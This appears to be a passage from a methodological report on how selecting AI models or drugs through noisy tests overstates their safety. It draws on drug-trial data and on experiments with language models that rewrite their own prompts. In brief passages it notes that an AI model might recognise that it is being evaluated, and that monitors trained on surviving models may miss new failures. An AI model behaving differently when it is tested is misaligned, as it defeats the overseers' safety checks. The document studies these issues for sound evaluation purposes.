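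The bias is easiest to calculate when all K candidates have the same true failure rate and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation e. The overstatement is then e × m(K), where m(K) is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. m(K) is 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for 16. A common approximation, the square root of 2 ln K, works only for large K. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, which is over 60% too high.

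If the candidates really differ, the formula becomes:

overstatement of safety = (1 − reliability) × σ × m(K)

This is the formula for a pass mark with m(K) in place of φ(z) / Φ(z), and it has the same trouble with low failure rates. For the best of 16 candidates in the running example, it predicts an average score of −0.85%, which is impossible. Exact counting gives these averages:

| Candidates tested on 300 prompts | Best candidate's score | Its true failure rate | Overstatement of safety |
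|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64% | 0.98% | 0.34 points |
| 16 | 0.15% | 0.61% | 0.46 points |

Testing 16 candidates instead of four gives the developer a safer model on average. But the model's score is now only about a quarter of its true failure rate.

### Adding a second gate

Suppose the developer puts the candidates that passed the first gate through a second one, with 300 fresh prompts and the same limit of three failures. These candidates would fail 0.92% of the new prompts on average, and about 69% of the candidates would pass again, leaving 25% of the original pool.

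Each remaining candidate has now answered 600 prompts. Those with s failures in total have an average true failure rate of (2 + s) / (100 + 600). The frequency of each total is the sum of the probabilities of every pair of results that produces it, with neither result above three.

| Total failures at both gates | Share of candidates that passed both | Average true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.29% |
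| 1 | 14% | 0.43% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.57% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.71% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.86% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.00% |
| 6 | 7% | 1.14% |

These candidates average 3.00 failures in 600 prompts, or 0.50%, but their average true failure rate is (2 + 3.00) / 700, or 0.71%. The reliability rule gives the same answer. The reliability of 600 prompts is 600 / 700, or 86%, so luck accounts for 14% of the apparent 1.50-point improvement, or 0.21 points.

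The candidates that passed both gates have an average failure rate of 0.50% at each gate. The second gate removed unlucky results just as the first did, so its scores are also biased and don't confirm the first gate's. On a third test with no pass rule, the same candidates would average 0.71%, over 40% more failures than at either gate.

The extra gate does leave a safer group of candidates. The share with a true failure rate above 1% falls from 38% after one gate to 22% after two.

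A second test has the opposite effect if the developer uses it as a second chance. Suppose candidates that fail the first test can try again on 300 fresh prompts. About 11% of the original pool would fail the first time and pass the second. These candidates' passing scores would average 0.71%, but their true failure rate would average 1.39%. If the developer counted both attempts, the candidates' average score would be 1.29%, much closer to the true rate.

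### When stages share prompts, results or errors

The two-gate calculation assumes that the second set of prompts is new. If the developer reused the same 300 prompts and the candidates gave the same answers, every candidate that passed the first gate would pass the second, so the average score would still be 0.57% and the average true failure rate 0.92%. If their answers varied between gates, the second gate would remove some of the luck from the scores, but not the luck of having drawn an easy set of prompts.

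Reusing only some of the prompts leaves part of the bias. Suppose the second test has no pass rule, and half of its 300 prompts come from the first test. Candidates that passed the first test would average 0.57% on the reused prompts and 0.92% on the new ones, or 0.75% overall.

The developer would also get 0.75% by running 300 new prompts without a pass rule and pooling them with the gate results. Brückner, Titman and Jaki (2017), in *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials*, derived a similar result for clinical trials that pick the most promising treatment partway through. When each treatment has its own control group, the final bias is roughly the original bias multiplied by the share of the final data collected before the choice. So if the developer followed the 300-prompt gate with 2,700 new prompts, pooling everything would leave a tenth of the overstatement, or about 0.04 points.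 The new prompts alone would give an unbiased but slightly noisier estimate.

If the developer pools the results before deciding rather than after, more candidates pass, but the overstatement stays almost the same, at about 0.2 percentage points. A single gate that allowed six failures in 600 prompts would pass 32% of candidates, with an average passing score of 0.59% and a true failure rate of 0.79%. The two separate gates pass only 25%, because they also reject a candidate with one failure in the first set and five in the second.

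Shared errors among candidates affect the two kinds of selection differently. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options have equal value, and each is equally likely to look better or worse than it is by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time, and the chooser will pick one that does. If the errors always match, this happens 50% of the time and the bias disappears. Brückner and colleagues found a similar benefit when several treatments share a control group, because a fluke in that group shifts every comparison the same way.

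When the pass mark is fixed, an easy set of prompts makes every candidate more likely to pass, because it raises all their scores. The correlation between two tests would not show this shared error, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. A developer that estimates reliability from that correlation may therefore underestimate the bias at its gate. It could estimate the shared error by running one unchanged model on several separate sets of prompts and comparing the average scores.

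Neither the reliability rule nor a larger sample corrects an error that occurs at every stage, such as an automatic grader that misses a fifth of harmful answers at both gates.

### When the bias is small enough to ignore

The reliability rule multiplies the apparent improvement by the share of the variation due to noise, so the bias is small whenever either is small. The table changes one feature of the original gate at a time.

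| Gate and pool | Share passing | Average passing score | Average true failure rate | Overstatement of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 failures in 300 | 36% | 0.57% | 0.92% | 0.36 points |
| At most 30 failures in 3,000 | 27% | 0.60% | 0.65% | 0.05 points |
| At most 15 failures in 300 | 95% | 1.77% | 1.83% | 0.06 points |
| No failures in 300 | 6% | 0.00% | 0.50% | 0.50 points |
| At most 3 failures in 300, candidates more alike | 19% | 0.78% | 1.72% | 0.94 points |

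With 3,000 prompts, the reliability rises to 97%. The overstatement is then about a fourteenth of the true failure rate, which is too small to change most decisions. Candidates that pass the longer test are also safer, because fewer bad ones get through by luck.

A limit of 15 failures reduces the bias in a less useful way. Nearly every candidate passes, so the scores are almost free of selection, but the gate hardly improves on the original pool. Candidates with perfect scores are the safest group in the table, but they still fail an average of one in every 200 prompts.

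In the last row, the pool's average true failure rate is still 2%, but the candidates differ only about a third as much (their true rates follow a Beta(20, 980) distribution). The same 300-prompt test now has a reliability of 23%. The passing candidates seem to fail less than half as often as the pool average, but most of that improvement is luck. This case may resemble a choice between neighbouring checkpoints of one model more closely than the original example does.

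When a developer picks the best candidate, the bias is smaller if the real differences between candidates are large compared with the noise. Smith and Winkler calculated this for three options with evenly spaced true values. With a gap of one standard deviation of the error between neighbours, the bias is still 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for equal options. It falls to 0.21 with a gap of two and to 0.07 with a gap of three, when the chooser finds the truly best option 98% of the time. These are corrected figures. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one, which could have led readers to dismiss the bias too soon.

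The rarer the failures, the larger the test needs to be. Suppose candidates fail on average once in 5,000 prompts, with true rates that follow a Beta(2, 9,998) distribution. A 300-prompt test has a reliability of about 3%, and about 94% of candidates have no failures at all. Almost every candidate meets a limit of three failures, so selection bias is very small, but the test barely distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. To match the 75% reliability of the original example, the developer would need 30,000 prompts.

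## What drug trials show when a treatment passes one phase and is tested again

According to the calculations, candidates that pass a noisy gate will do worse, on average, when retested. Drug trials provide real data for checking this prediction, because researchers test the same compound in successive phases and publish many of the results.

Most of this evidence is about benefit. Harm is closer to what an AI safety test measures, but researchers have seldom compared it across phases in a way that separates luck from other causes. Benefit is still the better parallel in one respect, because regression to the mean mainly affects the score that decides which candidates pass, and in phase II that score usually measures benefit.

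### Cancer treatments in phase II and phase III

In *Comparison of Outcomes of Phase II Studies and Subsequent Randomized Control Studies*, Zia and colleagues (2005) searched for phase III trials of chemotherapy in advanced solid cancers published between July 1998 and June 2003. Of the 181 they found, 43 used exactly the same regimens as 49 earlier phase II studies. The response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a set amount) was lower in 81% of these phase III trials than in the phase II studies. The average drop was 12.9 percentage points. Only 12 of the 43 phase III trials were positive.

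If nobody had selected the treatments and the two phases differed only by chance, about half of the phase III trials would have had lower response rates than the phase II trials before them. So something pushed the phase II results up or the phase III results down.

A rough calculation suggests that luck could explain much of the drop, but could explain all of it only if selection were very strict. Suppose each phase II study treats 40 patients and the true response rate is 30%. The standard deviation of a study's result is then about 7.2 points. If all treatments were equally good and researchers took the half with the best results into phase III, response rates would fall by about 5.8 points on average. They would have to take only the top tenth to get a drop close to 12.9 points. When treatments truly differ, the same selection produces a smaller drop.

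Milder selection produces a smaller bias. *A Utility Score Framework for Dose Optimization Studies with Binary Efficacy-Safety Endpoints* (2026) simulates trials that start with competing doses and continue with the one that looks better. In one case, the doses were equally good, with a true response rate of 40%, and 60 of the 200 patients in the final estimate came from the first stage. That estimate was about one percentage point too high. Selection could bias only the first-stage data, which made up 30% of the total, so the first-stage estimate alone must have been about 3.5 points too high.

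Differences between phase II and phase III patients probably explain some of the drop that Zia and colleagues found. According to *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017), a report by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase II patients generally don't have other diseases that might obscure a drug's effect. Phase III patients are more like the people who will eventually use the drug. If they are also sicker, fewer of them may respond, even to a treatment that wasn't selected for its phase II results.

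The small size of phase II studies matters mainly because it makes their results noisier, so treatments that pass are more likely to have done so partly by chance. Zia and colleagues found that larger phase II studies tended to predict phase III success better, although this trend was not statistically significant.

Randomised trials help to separate selection from changes in patients. If the patients in phase III are sicker, the control group should do worse too, so the comparison between the groups should change less. *Comparison of treatment effect from randomised controlled phase II trials* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compared hazard ratios from 57 randomised phase II trials with those from matched phase III trials of the same treatment for the same cancer in the same setting. A hazard ratio of 0.70 for survival means that patients on the new treatment died at 70% of the rate in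 the control group.

On average, the phase II hazard ratio was 0.74 times the phase III one for progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and 0.73 times for overall survival. Liang and colleagues describe the phase II effects as 26% and 27% larger, but the benefit can shrink by much more than that. At these ratios, a phase II hazard ratio of 0.70 corresponds to about 0.95 in phase III, so a 30% reduction in the death rate shrinks to about 5%. Only 15 of the 57 phase III trials were positive.

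This is probably the best evidence for selection among the comparisons of cancer trials, because the treatments were the same and each trial had its own control group. It is still imperfect, because a treatment can work better in some patients than in others. Selection was also not strict. Some treatments must have gone forward after a phase II trial that was not positive, since a positive phase II result was the only predictor of a positive phase III result.

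*Comparison of randomized phase II studies (RP2s) and subsequent randomized controlled studies* (Bin, Pond and Chen, 2009) found a smaller gap. Response rates differed by 3.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, and the two phases agreed in 11 of the 16 pairs. Only those 16 of the initial 196 randomised phase II studies had a matching later trial, so the result is too imprecise to be strong evidence against Liang and colleagues' finding.

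### How a comparison can hide regression

Vreman, Belitser and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy gap between phase II and subsequent phase III studies in oncology*, found very small average differences between the phases. They took all the cancer drugs that the European Medicines Agency approved between 2007 and 2016 and made 81 matches between phase II and phase III, covering 252 trials. Response rates were 4.2 percentage points lower in phase III and overall survival was 0.3 months shorter, but progression-free survival was 2.1 months longer.

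This result is compatible with a strong winner's curse. The comparison excluded drugs that failed in phase III and never won approval, so the drugs it included had often been lucky in both phases. In the earlier two-gate example, the average scores at the two gates also matched, although both were too good. Zia and colleagues, by contrast, included phase III trials that failed.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by using only the models it released to check how well early test scores predicted later ones. Models that did badly on the later tests would be missing, so the early tests would look more trustworthy than they were. The check has to include every candidate that passed the early tests.

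The change in response rate also varied widely around the average, from a fall of 46.6 points to a rise of 47.3, with a standard deviation of 17.4. If a phase II trial with 40 patients and a phase III trial with 200 both had a true response rate of 30%, the difference between their results would have a standard deviation of only about eight points from chance alone. Much of the variation therefore probably came from real differences between the trials. Vreman and colleagues found that previous treatment, cancer type, randomisation and several other features were associated with differences between the phases. For any single drug, these features could easily outweigh the average effect of selection.

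Regression to the mean should be strong in cancer research, because few of the drugs that enter trials succeed. The editorial *Overestimated treatment effects in randomised phase II trials* cites an estimate that 3.4% of cancer drug programmes that start phase I end in registration. The pool average in the reliability rule is therefore close to no benefit, so an impressive result can fall far when the drug is tested again. Some statisticians therefore lower the phase II estimate before using it to plan phase III.

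### Stopping a trial when the results look good

Researchers sometimes check the data partway through a trial and stop early if the treatment already seems to work. A developer does something similar when it stops testing as soon as a model's scores look good enough. *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* (Liu and Garrison, 2022) simulated a million such trials to measure how much early stopping exaggerates the benefit.

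The simulation was based on a real trial of a blood thinner, with about 500 patients followed for about two years. A panel of four physicians and four pharmacists supplied the assumed drug effects: half of all drugs do nothing, 39% cut the risk by about 15%, 5% cut it by about 35%, 1% cut it by about 60%, and 5% raise it by about 20%. Each trial had one interim check with a strict statistical threshold, and 4.7% stopped there. In those trials, the median apparent reduction in risk was 55% and the median true reduction was 39%.

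Liu and Garrison repeated the simulation with trials that ran to their planned end and with much larger trials that stopped early. The table gives medians for the trials that found a statistically significant benefit.

| Simulated trials | Patients | Bad outcomes observed | Overstatement of the risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size, stopped early | 541 | 72 | 14.9 points |
| Typical size, run to the end | 771 | 194 | 5.3 points |
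| Large, stopped early | 9,616 | 588 | 2.3 points |

Even the trials that ran to the end overstated the benefit, because the table includes only those that reached significance. The number of bad outcomes, such as blood clots, affected the size of the overstatement more than whether a trial stopped early. Raising the stopping threshold from two standard errors to three reduced the overstatement only from 15.7 points to 14.5.

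The result also depends on the assumed pool of drugs. When Liu and Garrison assumed that fewer drugs work, the typical overstatement rose from 14.9 to 23.9 points. Still, early stopping mostly exaggerated real benefits, since under all their main settings fewer than 1% of the trials that showed a significant benefit tested drugs that truly did harm.

In a simulation, selection and noise are the only causes of exaggeration because the patients and the endpoint stay the same, which isn't always true of real trials. Liu and Garrison compared their results with an earlier study that matched 91 real trials that had stopped early with trials of the same questions that had not. The exaggeration in the real trials was close to what the simulation predicted, which makes it more likely that selection was the main cause there too.

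In an AI safety test, a model failure is the equivalent of a bad outcome in a drug trial. A candidate that passes the 300-prompt gate has at most three failures. Liu and Garrison recommend at least 250 bad outcomes to keep the overstatement below five points. Their number applies only to trials like theirs, but it gives some idea of scale, since a developer would need about 25,000 prompts to see 250 failures from a model that fails 1% of the time.

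### Toxicity at the dose a trial selects

Phase I cancer trials select doses directly on harm. Researchers look for the highest dose with acceptable toxicity. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* explains that this usually means 20% to 30% of patients have a side effect severe enough to limit the dose.

These trials are small, so luck strongly affects their results. Suppose researchers accept a dose if at most one of six patients has a dose-limiting side effect. A dose that causes such side effects in 30% of patients would pass 42% of the time, and the measured rate in the trials it passed would average only 12%, a very strong case of the winner's curse.

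But the trial can also err in the other direction. Under the same rule, a dose that causes such side effects in only 15% of patients would fail 22% of the time, when it would seem to cause them in at least a third of patients. Researchers would then settle for a lower dose than necessary. *Design considerations for dose-expansion cohorts in phase I trials* examines simulated trials in which researchers treat more patients at the chosen dose, called an expansion cohort, and then reconsider the dose. With the new data, they had a 50% chance of recommending a higher one. So although a dose that passes tends to look safer than it is, dose-finding trials do not always choose doses that are too toxic.

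Expansion cohorts could serve as retests in real trials too. *Expansion cohorts in phase 1 oncology trials* (Colomina, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 479 phase I trials that had them, with a median of 27 extra patients. An earlier summary of the same review, *The characteristics, objectives and outcomes of expansion cohorts in phase I oncology* (Herrero Colomina, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reported that only 5.2% of the trials changed the recommended dose afterwards.

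Researchers changed the dose in 5.2% of the trials, but a better dose may have been available in many more, so this doesn't show that the first choice was usually right. Only 43% of the trials listed safety as an aim of the expansion cohort, and only 24% gave a statistical justification for it.

Short observation can hide a drug's toxicity even when luck played no part in choosing the dose. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* cites a review of 445 patients in 36 phase I trials, in which 57% of the severe side effects appeared after the first cycle of treatment. Researchers typically choose the dose based on the first cycle. Enrolling more patients would not solve this problem unless researchers also followed them for longer. Short safety tests of an AI model have a similar weakness if the model misbehaves only late in a long task.

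Toxicity doesn't always look worse in later phases. *Inefficiencies and Patient Burdens in the Development of the Targeted Cancer Drug Sorafenib* reports that the rate of serious adverse events for sorafenib alone was 16.7% in phase II and 10.4% in phase III. This is only one drug, but it is a direct comparison of the same kind of harm, and the rate fell where the winner's curse would have made it rise. Phase II researchers were mainly looking for benefit, so chance variation in harm rates may have had little effect on which treatments advanced.

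### The FDA's 22 cases

In a 2017 report, FDA staff described 22 drugs, vaccines and medical devices whose promising phase II results did not hold up in phase III. Phase III trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven.

The eight cases with safety problems don't show how often a product that looks safe in phase II turns out to be harmful. The FDA picked its cases as illustrations "from a large pool of similar examples" and tried to cover many kinds of products and patients. It also left out products whose phase III results matched or beat their phase II results. The FDA did not try to establish why each result changed, but the trial designs suggest some possible reasons.

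| Product | Earlier result | Phase III result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine injection (schizophrenia) | No new safety concerns | Sedation or delirium after injection in about 1.2% of patients | More chances to see an uncommon harm |
| Semagacestat (Alzheimer's disease) | Less amyloid-beta protein in the blood over 14 weeks | Worse thinking and at least double the risk of skin cancer | Longer trial, different endpoint |
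| Torcetrapib (heart disease) | Better cholesterol levels | 58% higher risk of death | Different endpoint, over 15,000 patients |
| V710 (staph vaccine) | Good antibody response, no serious harm attributed to it | More deaths among vaccinated patients who became infected | Different patients, fewer injections |
| Figitumumab (lung cancer) | More tumours seemed to shrink | Treatment-related deaths of 5%, against 1% in the control group | Different endpoint, errors in the phase II data |
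| Factor VIIa (stroke) | Fewer deaths and better recovery | No clinical benefit and more blood clots | About twice as many patients |

Luck may have played no role in most of these cases. Torcetrapib improved cholesterol in both phases, but the improvement did not lead to fewer heart attacks. Some phase II patients also had small rises in blood pressure, and the increase was significant in phase III. The semagacestat trial was planned to last 18 months, which gave harms much more time to appear.

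A small trial can miss a harm without any selection, as olanzapine shows. If a drug harms 1.2% of patients, a trial of 100 has about a 30% chance of including no cases. In the case of figitumumab, its maker, Pfizer, found after phase III that some phase II patients had been counted as responding without confirmation that their tumours had shrunk. Pfizer retracted the article, and the corrected response rate was lower. The error resembles one made by a faulty automatic grader rather than one caused by a lucky sample.

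Factor VIIa comes closest to a plain case of regression to the mean. In a blinded, placebo-controlled trial of 399 patients, the drug reduced bleeding, lowered mortality and improved recovery after 90 days. In a second trial of nearly 850 patients, it again reduced bleeding, but about 20% of patients died whether they received the drug or a placebo. The change in results may have had other causes, such as differences in doses or patients.

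Even large trials can disagree by chance. Researchers tested a capsaicin patch for HIV-related nerve pain in two similarly designed trials, with 800 patients in all. In the first trial, patients who got the patch had significantly more pain relief than the control group, but the second trial did not replicate the result. The patch would have looked effective if researchers had run only the first trial.

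### Safety warnings after approval

Drugs also face a much larger test once doctors can prescribe them. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* follows 52 cancer drugs that reached the US market through a faster route. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* follows US drugs for rare diseases for a median of 6.7 years. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* counts European warnings issued by April 2013. *How safe are new drugs?* counts withdrawals in Canada.

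| Drugs and approval years | Number | Later event | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated cancer drugs, 2011–2020 | 52 | Any FDA safety action | 69.2% |
| US accelerated cancer drugs, 2011–2020 | 52 | New boxed warning | 11.5% |
| US orphan drugs, 1999–2018 | 214 | Any safety-related label change | 69.2% |
| US orphan drugs, 1999–2018 | 214 | New or stronger boxed warning, or suspension | 14.5% |
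| EU drugs, 2001–2010 | 185 | Safety communication or withdrawal | 28.6% |
| Canadian drugs, 1990–2009 | 528 | Withdrawal for any reason | 4.2% |

A boxed warning is the most prominent warning on a US drug label. The shares vary widely with what researchers count. Most drugs in the two US groups had new safety information added to their labels, but few were withdrawn from the market. Of the 22 withdrawals in Canada, 19 were for safety.

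Earlier US studies fall in the middle of this range. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which about a third of new treatments approved between 2001 and 2010 later required significant safety actions. It also cites a study in which drugs had an estimated 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years, and half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years.

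None of these figures measures the winner's curse. To measure it, researchers would need the rate of a particular harm before and after approval, recorded in the same way. Counts of warnings also mostly reflect drugs that turned out more harmful than their trials suggested, because drugs that turned out less harmful add nothing to the counts to offset them.

Wider use alone can produce many new warnings. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 5,000. A trial with 3,000 people taking the drug has a 55% chance of producing no cases, but a million users would have about 200. This would happen even if researchers had developed only one drug, with no selection among candidates.

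*Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that monoclonal antibodies, a class of biological drugs, acquired new boxed warnings at a rate of 3.4% a year, and that those on the market longer had more. It gives wider use as one possible explanation. Among the cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 26 of the 33 that later gained traditional approval had a later safety action, compared with six of the 11 that left the market. This difference could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with drugs acquiring more warnings when they are used for longer or more widely.

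Drugs that are tested less before approval seem to have more safety problems afterwards. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that faster approval routes often rely on fewer and shorter trials, and cites studies that link faster approval to more safety events after approval. The winner's curse would predict this, since luck affects results more when there is less data. But shorter trials also miss harms that take time to develop, and drugs on faster routes may differ from others in ways that affect safety. The cited link does not show how much each of these causes contributes.

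### Safety models trained on the survivors

Selection can also distort the tools for judging safety. Drug researchers train computer models to predict a compound's toxicity from its structure, using data on compounds that earlier researchers chose to test. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) points out that compounds excluded on safety grounds left little or no data on what they would have done. Generative AI can now propose similar compounds, and researchers may use a safety model to judge them even though its training data barely covers compounds of that kind.

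Dunn and Beltran distinguish three error rates for such a model. The first is its error on compounds with known outcomes, which researchers normally report. The second is its error on all the compounds chemists historically proposed, including those they rejected. The third is its error on the new compounds it will have to judge. The gap between the reported error and the error in use has three parts, which come from past selection, a change in the compounds proposed, and a change in how people will use them.

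Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection by giving more weight to the kinds of compounds that rarely got through. But if a rule kept every compound of a certain kind out of testing, there is no data on that kind to reweight, and researchers need new experiments or outside evidence.

A hypothetical example from the paper shows how comparisons with surviving compounds can mislead researchers. Suppose 8% of the compounds chemists proposed in the past had a suspect structure, but only 1% of those fully tested did. If 15% of the compounds a new AI system proposes have this structure, that looks like a 15-fold increase over the tested compounds, but the real increase over past proposals is less than twofold. To know this, researchers need records of the compounds that nobody tested.

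Records of failed drugs can also reveal gaps in current tests. Dunn and Beltran describe a study of 51 compounds that a drug company had abandoned because of liver toxicity. At least one of the study's two laboratory tests flagged 38 of the compounds, but neither flagged the other 13. A study limited to successful drugs could not have found these misses. But a rejected compound is not necessarily dangerous. Blocking a certain ion channel is a traditional warning sign for heart rhythm problems. Verapamil blocks that channel but carries a low risk of the most feared rhythm problem because it also acts on another channel.

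Under their proposed framework, REGARD, researchers therefore check separately whether past selection has left a gap in the evidence and whether a new process has removed a safeguard without adequately replacing it. If either is true, they should gather more evidence or rely less on the safety model in decisions. The paper doesn't estimate how often such gaps cause harm, and its liver example doesn't show that removing a safeguard led to an injury.

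AI developers could face the same problem with monitors, systems that check models for misbehaviour. Suppose a developer trains a monitor only on transcripts from models that passed its safety gates. If a new training method produces a kind of model that the gates used to reject, the monitor's past accuracy is weak evidence of how well it will catch that model's failures.

### What carries over to AI

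Selection works the same way in drug trials and AI safety tests, but the size of its effect differs. The average drop of 12.9 points came from particular cancer treatments, patients and trial sizes, so it can't be used to correct an AI model's score. An AI developer can often run thousands of prompts, while a phase II trial has a few dozen patients, which makes the AI scores less noisy. But neighbouring checkpoints may differ much less than competing drugs do, so even a little noise could affect which one is selected.

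The biggest difference is that AI developers often retrain a model between tests, while drug researchers may change the dose or schedule between phases, as they did with V710, but not the compound. Retraining can hide regression to the mean, because a real improvement can offset the drop that follows a lucky score and leave the score unchanged. The equivalent of a phase III trial is therefore a retest of the unchanged model on new prompts.

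Developers can also use a control group, as drug trials do. Suppose a model that passed a gate does worse on a new set of prompts. If an older model, whose release didn't depend on the first set of prompts, gets worse by a similar amount, the new prompts are probably harder. If the older model's score stays the same, regression to the mean is a more likely explanation. Control groups gave Liang and colleagues the same advantage over comparisons of response rates alone.

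Blinding is harder to copy when testing AI models. Patients and doctors know they are in a drug trial, and their expectations may affect the results. In the capsaicin trials, researchers gave the control group a patch strong enough to irritate the skin but too weak to treat the pain, so that patients could not tell which patch they had. Unlike a drug, an AI model may itself recognise the trial, and comparing it with a control model would not reveal this if both recognised it.

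Drug companies can't ethically give a rejected drug to thousands more patients just to check the decision, but AI developers can usually run a rejected checkpoint through the later tests in an isolated environment without putting anyone at risk. Doing this for a random sample of rejected models would show how many had failed the gate through bad luck, and would provide the records of failure that drug safety models lack.

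## What experiments with language models show about selected scores

In October 2026, Hu and Tang reported experiments with language models that rewrite their own instructions. In some runs, they scored every version, accepted or rejected, on the same large test. They measured accuracy, not safety. But they took the items for choosing a version and the items for checking it from the same source, which rules out most explanations other than selection for a drop in accuracy between the two.

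### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Each run began with a short instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, a language model received the current instruction and four mistakes made with it, and wrote up to four new versions. A program scored these on the same small selection set every round and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance.

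The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For each task, Hu and Tang held out 600 items from both the writing and the choosing. Accuracy on these items stands in for the true rate.

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task. To see how much luck affected the choice, Hu and Tang picked each round's best rewrite using a few held-out items, then rescored it on others. When they used 16 items to pick, the best rewrite kept 1% to 51% of its apparent lead over the round's average. A noise model built on the same best-of-K formula as the earlier calculations predicted these shares with an average error of about six percentage points.

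Hu and Tang then preregistered a larger study, writing down their hypotheses and tests before the first run. The table shows the results of greedy acceptance, averaged over eight runs per setting. The overstatement is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model size and task | Real gain, 16 items | Overstatement, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Overstatement, 256 items |
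|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The overstatement was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just short of significance on Banking77. On that task, the loops with 16 items reported an average improvement of 12.5 points, although the instructions had not improved.

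The other preregistered hypotheses had weaker support. Larger selection sets led to better instructions on TREC but not on GSM8K. An earlier sign that greedy acceptance made models worse on Banking77 did not replicate. The procedure also had small flaws. Hu and Tang finished the analysis script after 16 of the 336 runs had ended, and 12 TREC questions were in both the held-out set and the pool for the other sets. Removing those questions did not change the conclusions.

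### How the overstatement builds up

For instructions accepted in the first round, the noise model's predictions matched the results well on average. With 16 items, it predicted that the accepted instruction's gain would look 9.0 points too large, and the observed figure was 9.1. But some individual predictions were much too high and others much too low. On Banking77, the noise model predicted 7.0 points and the observed figure was 12.9, based on only four accepted instructions.

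In later rounds, each newly accepted instruction added less overstatement than the noise model predicted for fresh items (5.2 points, compared with 9.7). This may be because the current instruction already had a lucky score on the same 16 items, so a new one had to be better or luckier to replace it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but they did not isolate it as the cause. A developer could also reject a safer model by comparing each new checkpoint with a predecessor that had a lucky score on the same prompts.

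Even so, the total kept rising. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 items, it was 1.7 points in the last ten.

When a loop has little left to gain, nearly all of its reported progress can be luck. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an already competent instruction, the average reported gains in the first four runs with 16 items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. Hu and Tang added four more runs after seeing these results and found a similar pattern. This may be the closest parallel to late checkpoints of a model already trained to be safe, because those checkpoints probably differ little from each other.

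The problem also appeared in GEPA, an optimizer that other researchers use to improve prompts. With 16 validation items, its reported gain was 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77, where the real gain was 1.2.

### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

If luck gets bad rewrites accepted, a stricter rule seems an obvious remedy. Hu and Tang tested three:

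- A significance test accepted a rewrite only if its lead was too large to put down easily to chance.
- A Bayesian rule discounted each measured gain using results from a pilot study.
- A select-then-confirm rule picked the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half.

None of the alternatives beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind it on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, though either difference could be due to chance. The significance test finished 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 behind with the larger one, because it was too strict to accept the good rewrites. Over eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted only two, compared with 22 for greedy acceptance.

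This doesn't mean a developer should release whichever model scores best. A bad release reaches users, while a self-improvement loop can undo a bad choice in the next round and misses an improvement if it rejects a good rewrite. The same half of the selection set was also used to confirm the choice in every round, so it gradually became part of the selection too.

Hu and Tang left the rule unchanged and scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This separate check removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But that error is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so one check of this size gives little information about a single run.

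### Test sets that researchers reused for years

Older evidence suggests that selection can do little harm. For almost a decade, researchers used the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, to develop image classifiers. If they had been picking designs that did well on those images only by chance, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy on new images, but they did not.

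Recht and colleagues checked whether reusing test sets had inflated classifiers' scores in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell, but the newer classifiers extended their lead over older ones, because each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse had not caused the drop. A new test set for handwritten digits gave a similar result.

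*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains part of this by how similar the models are to each other, which leaves fewer separate chances of a lucky score. It also cites other explanations, including that researchers often check only whether a new model beats the previous best and ignore models that don't.

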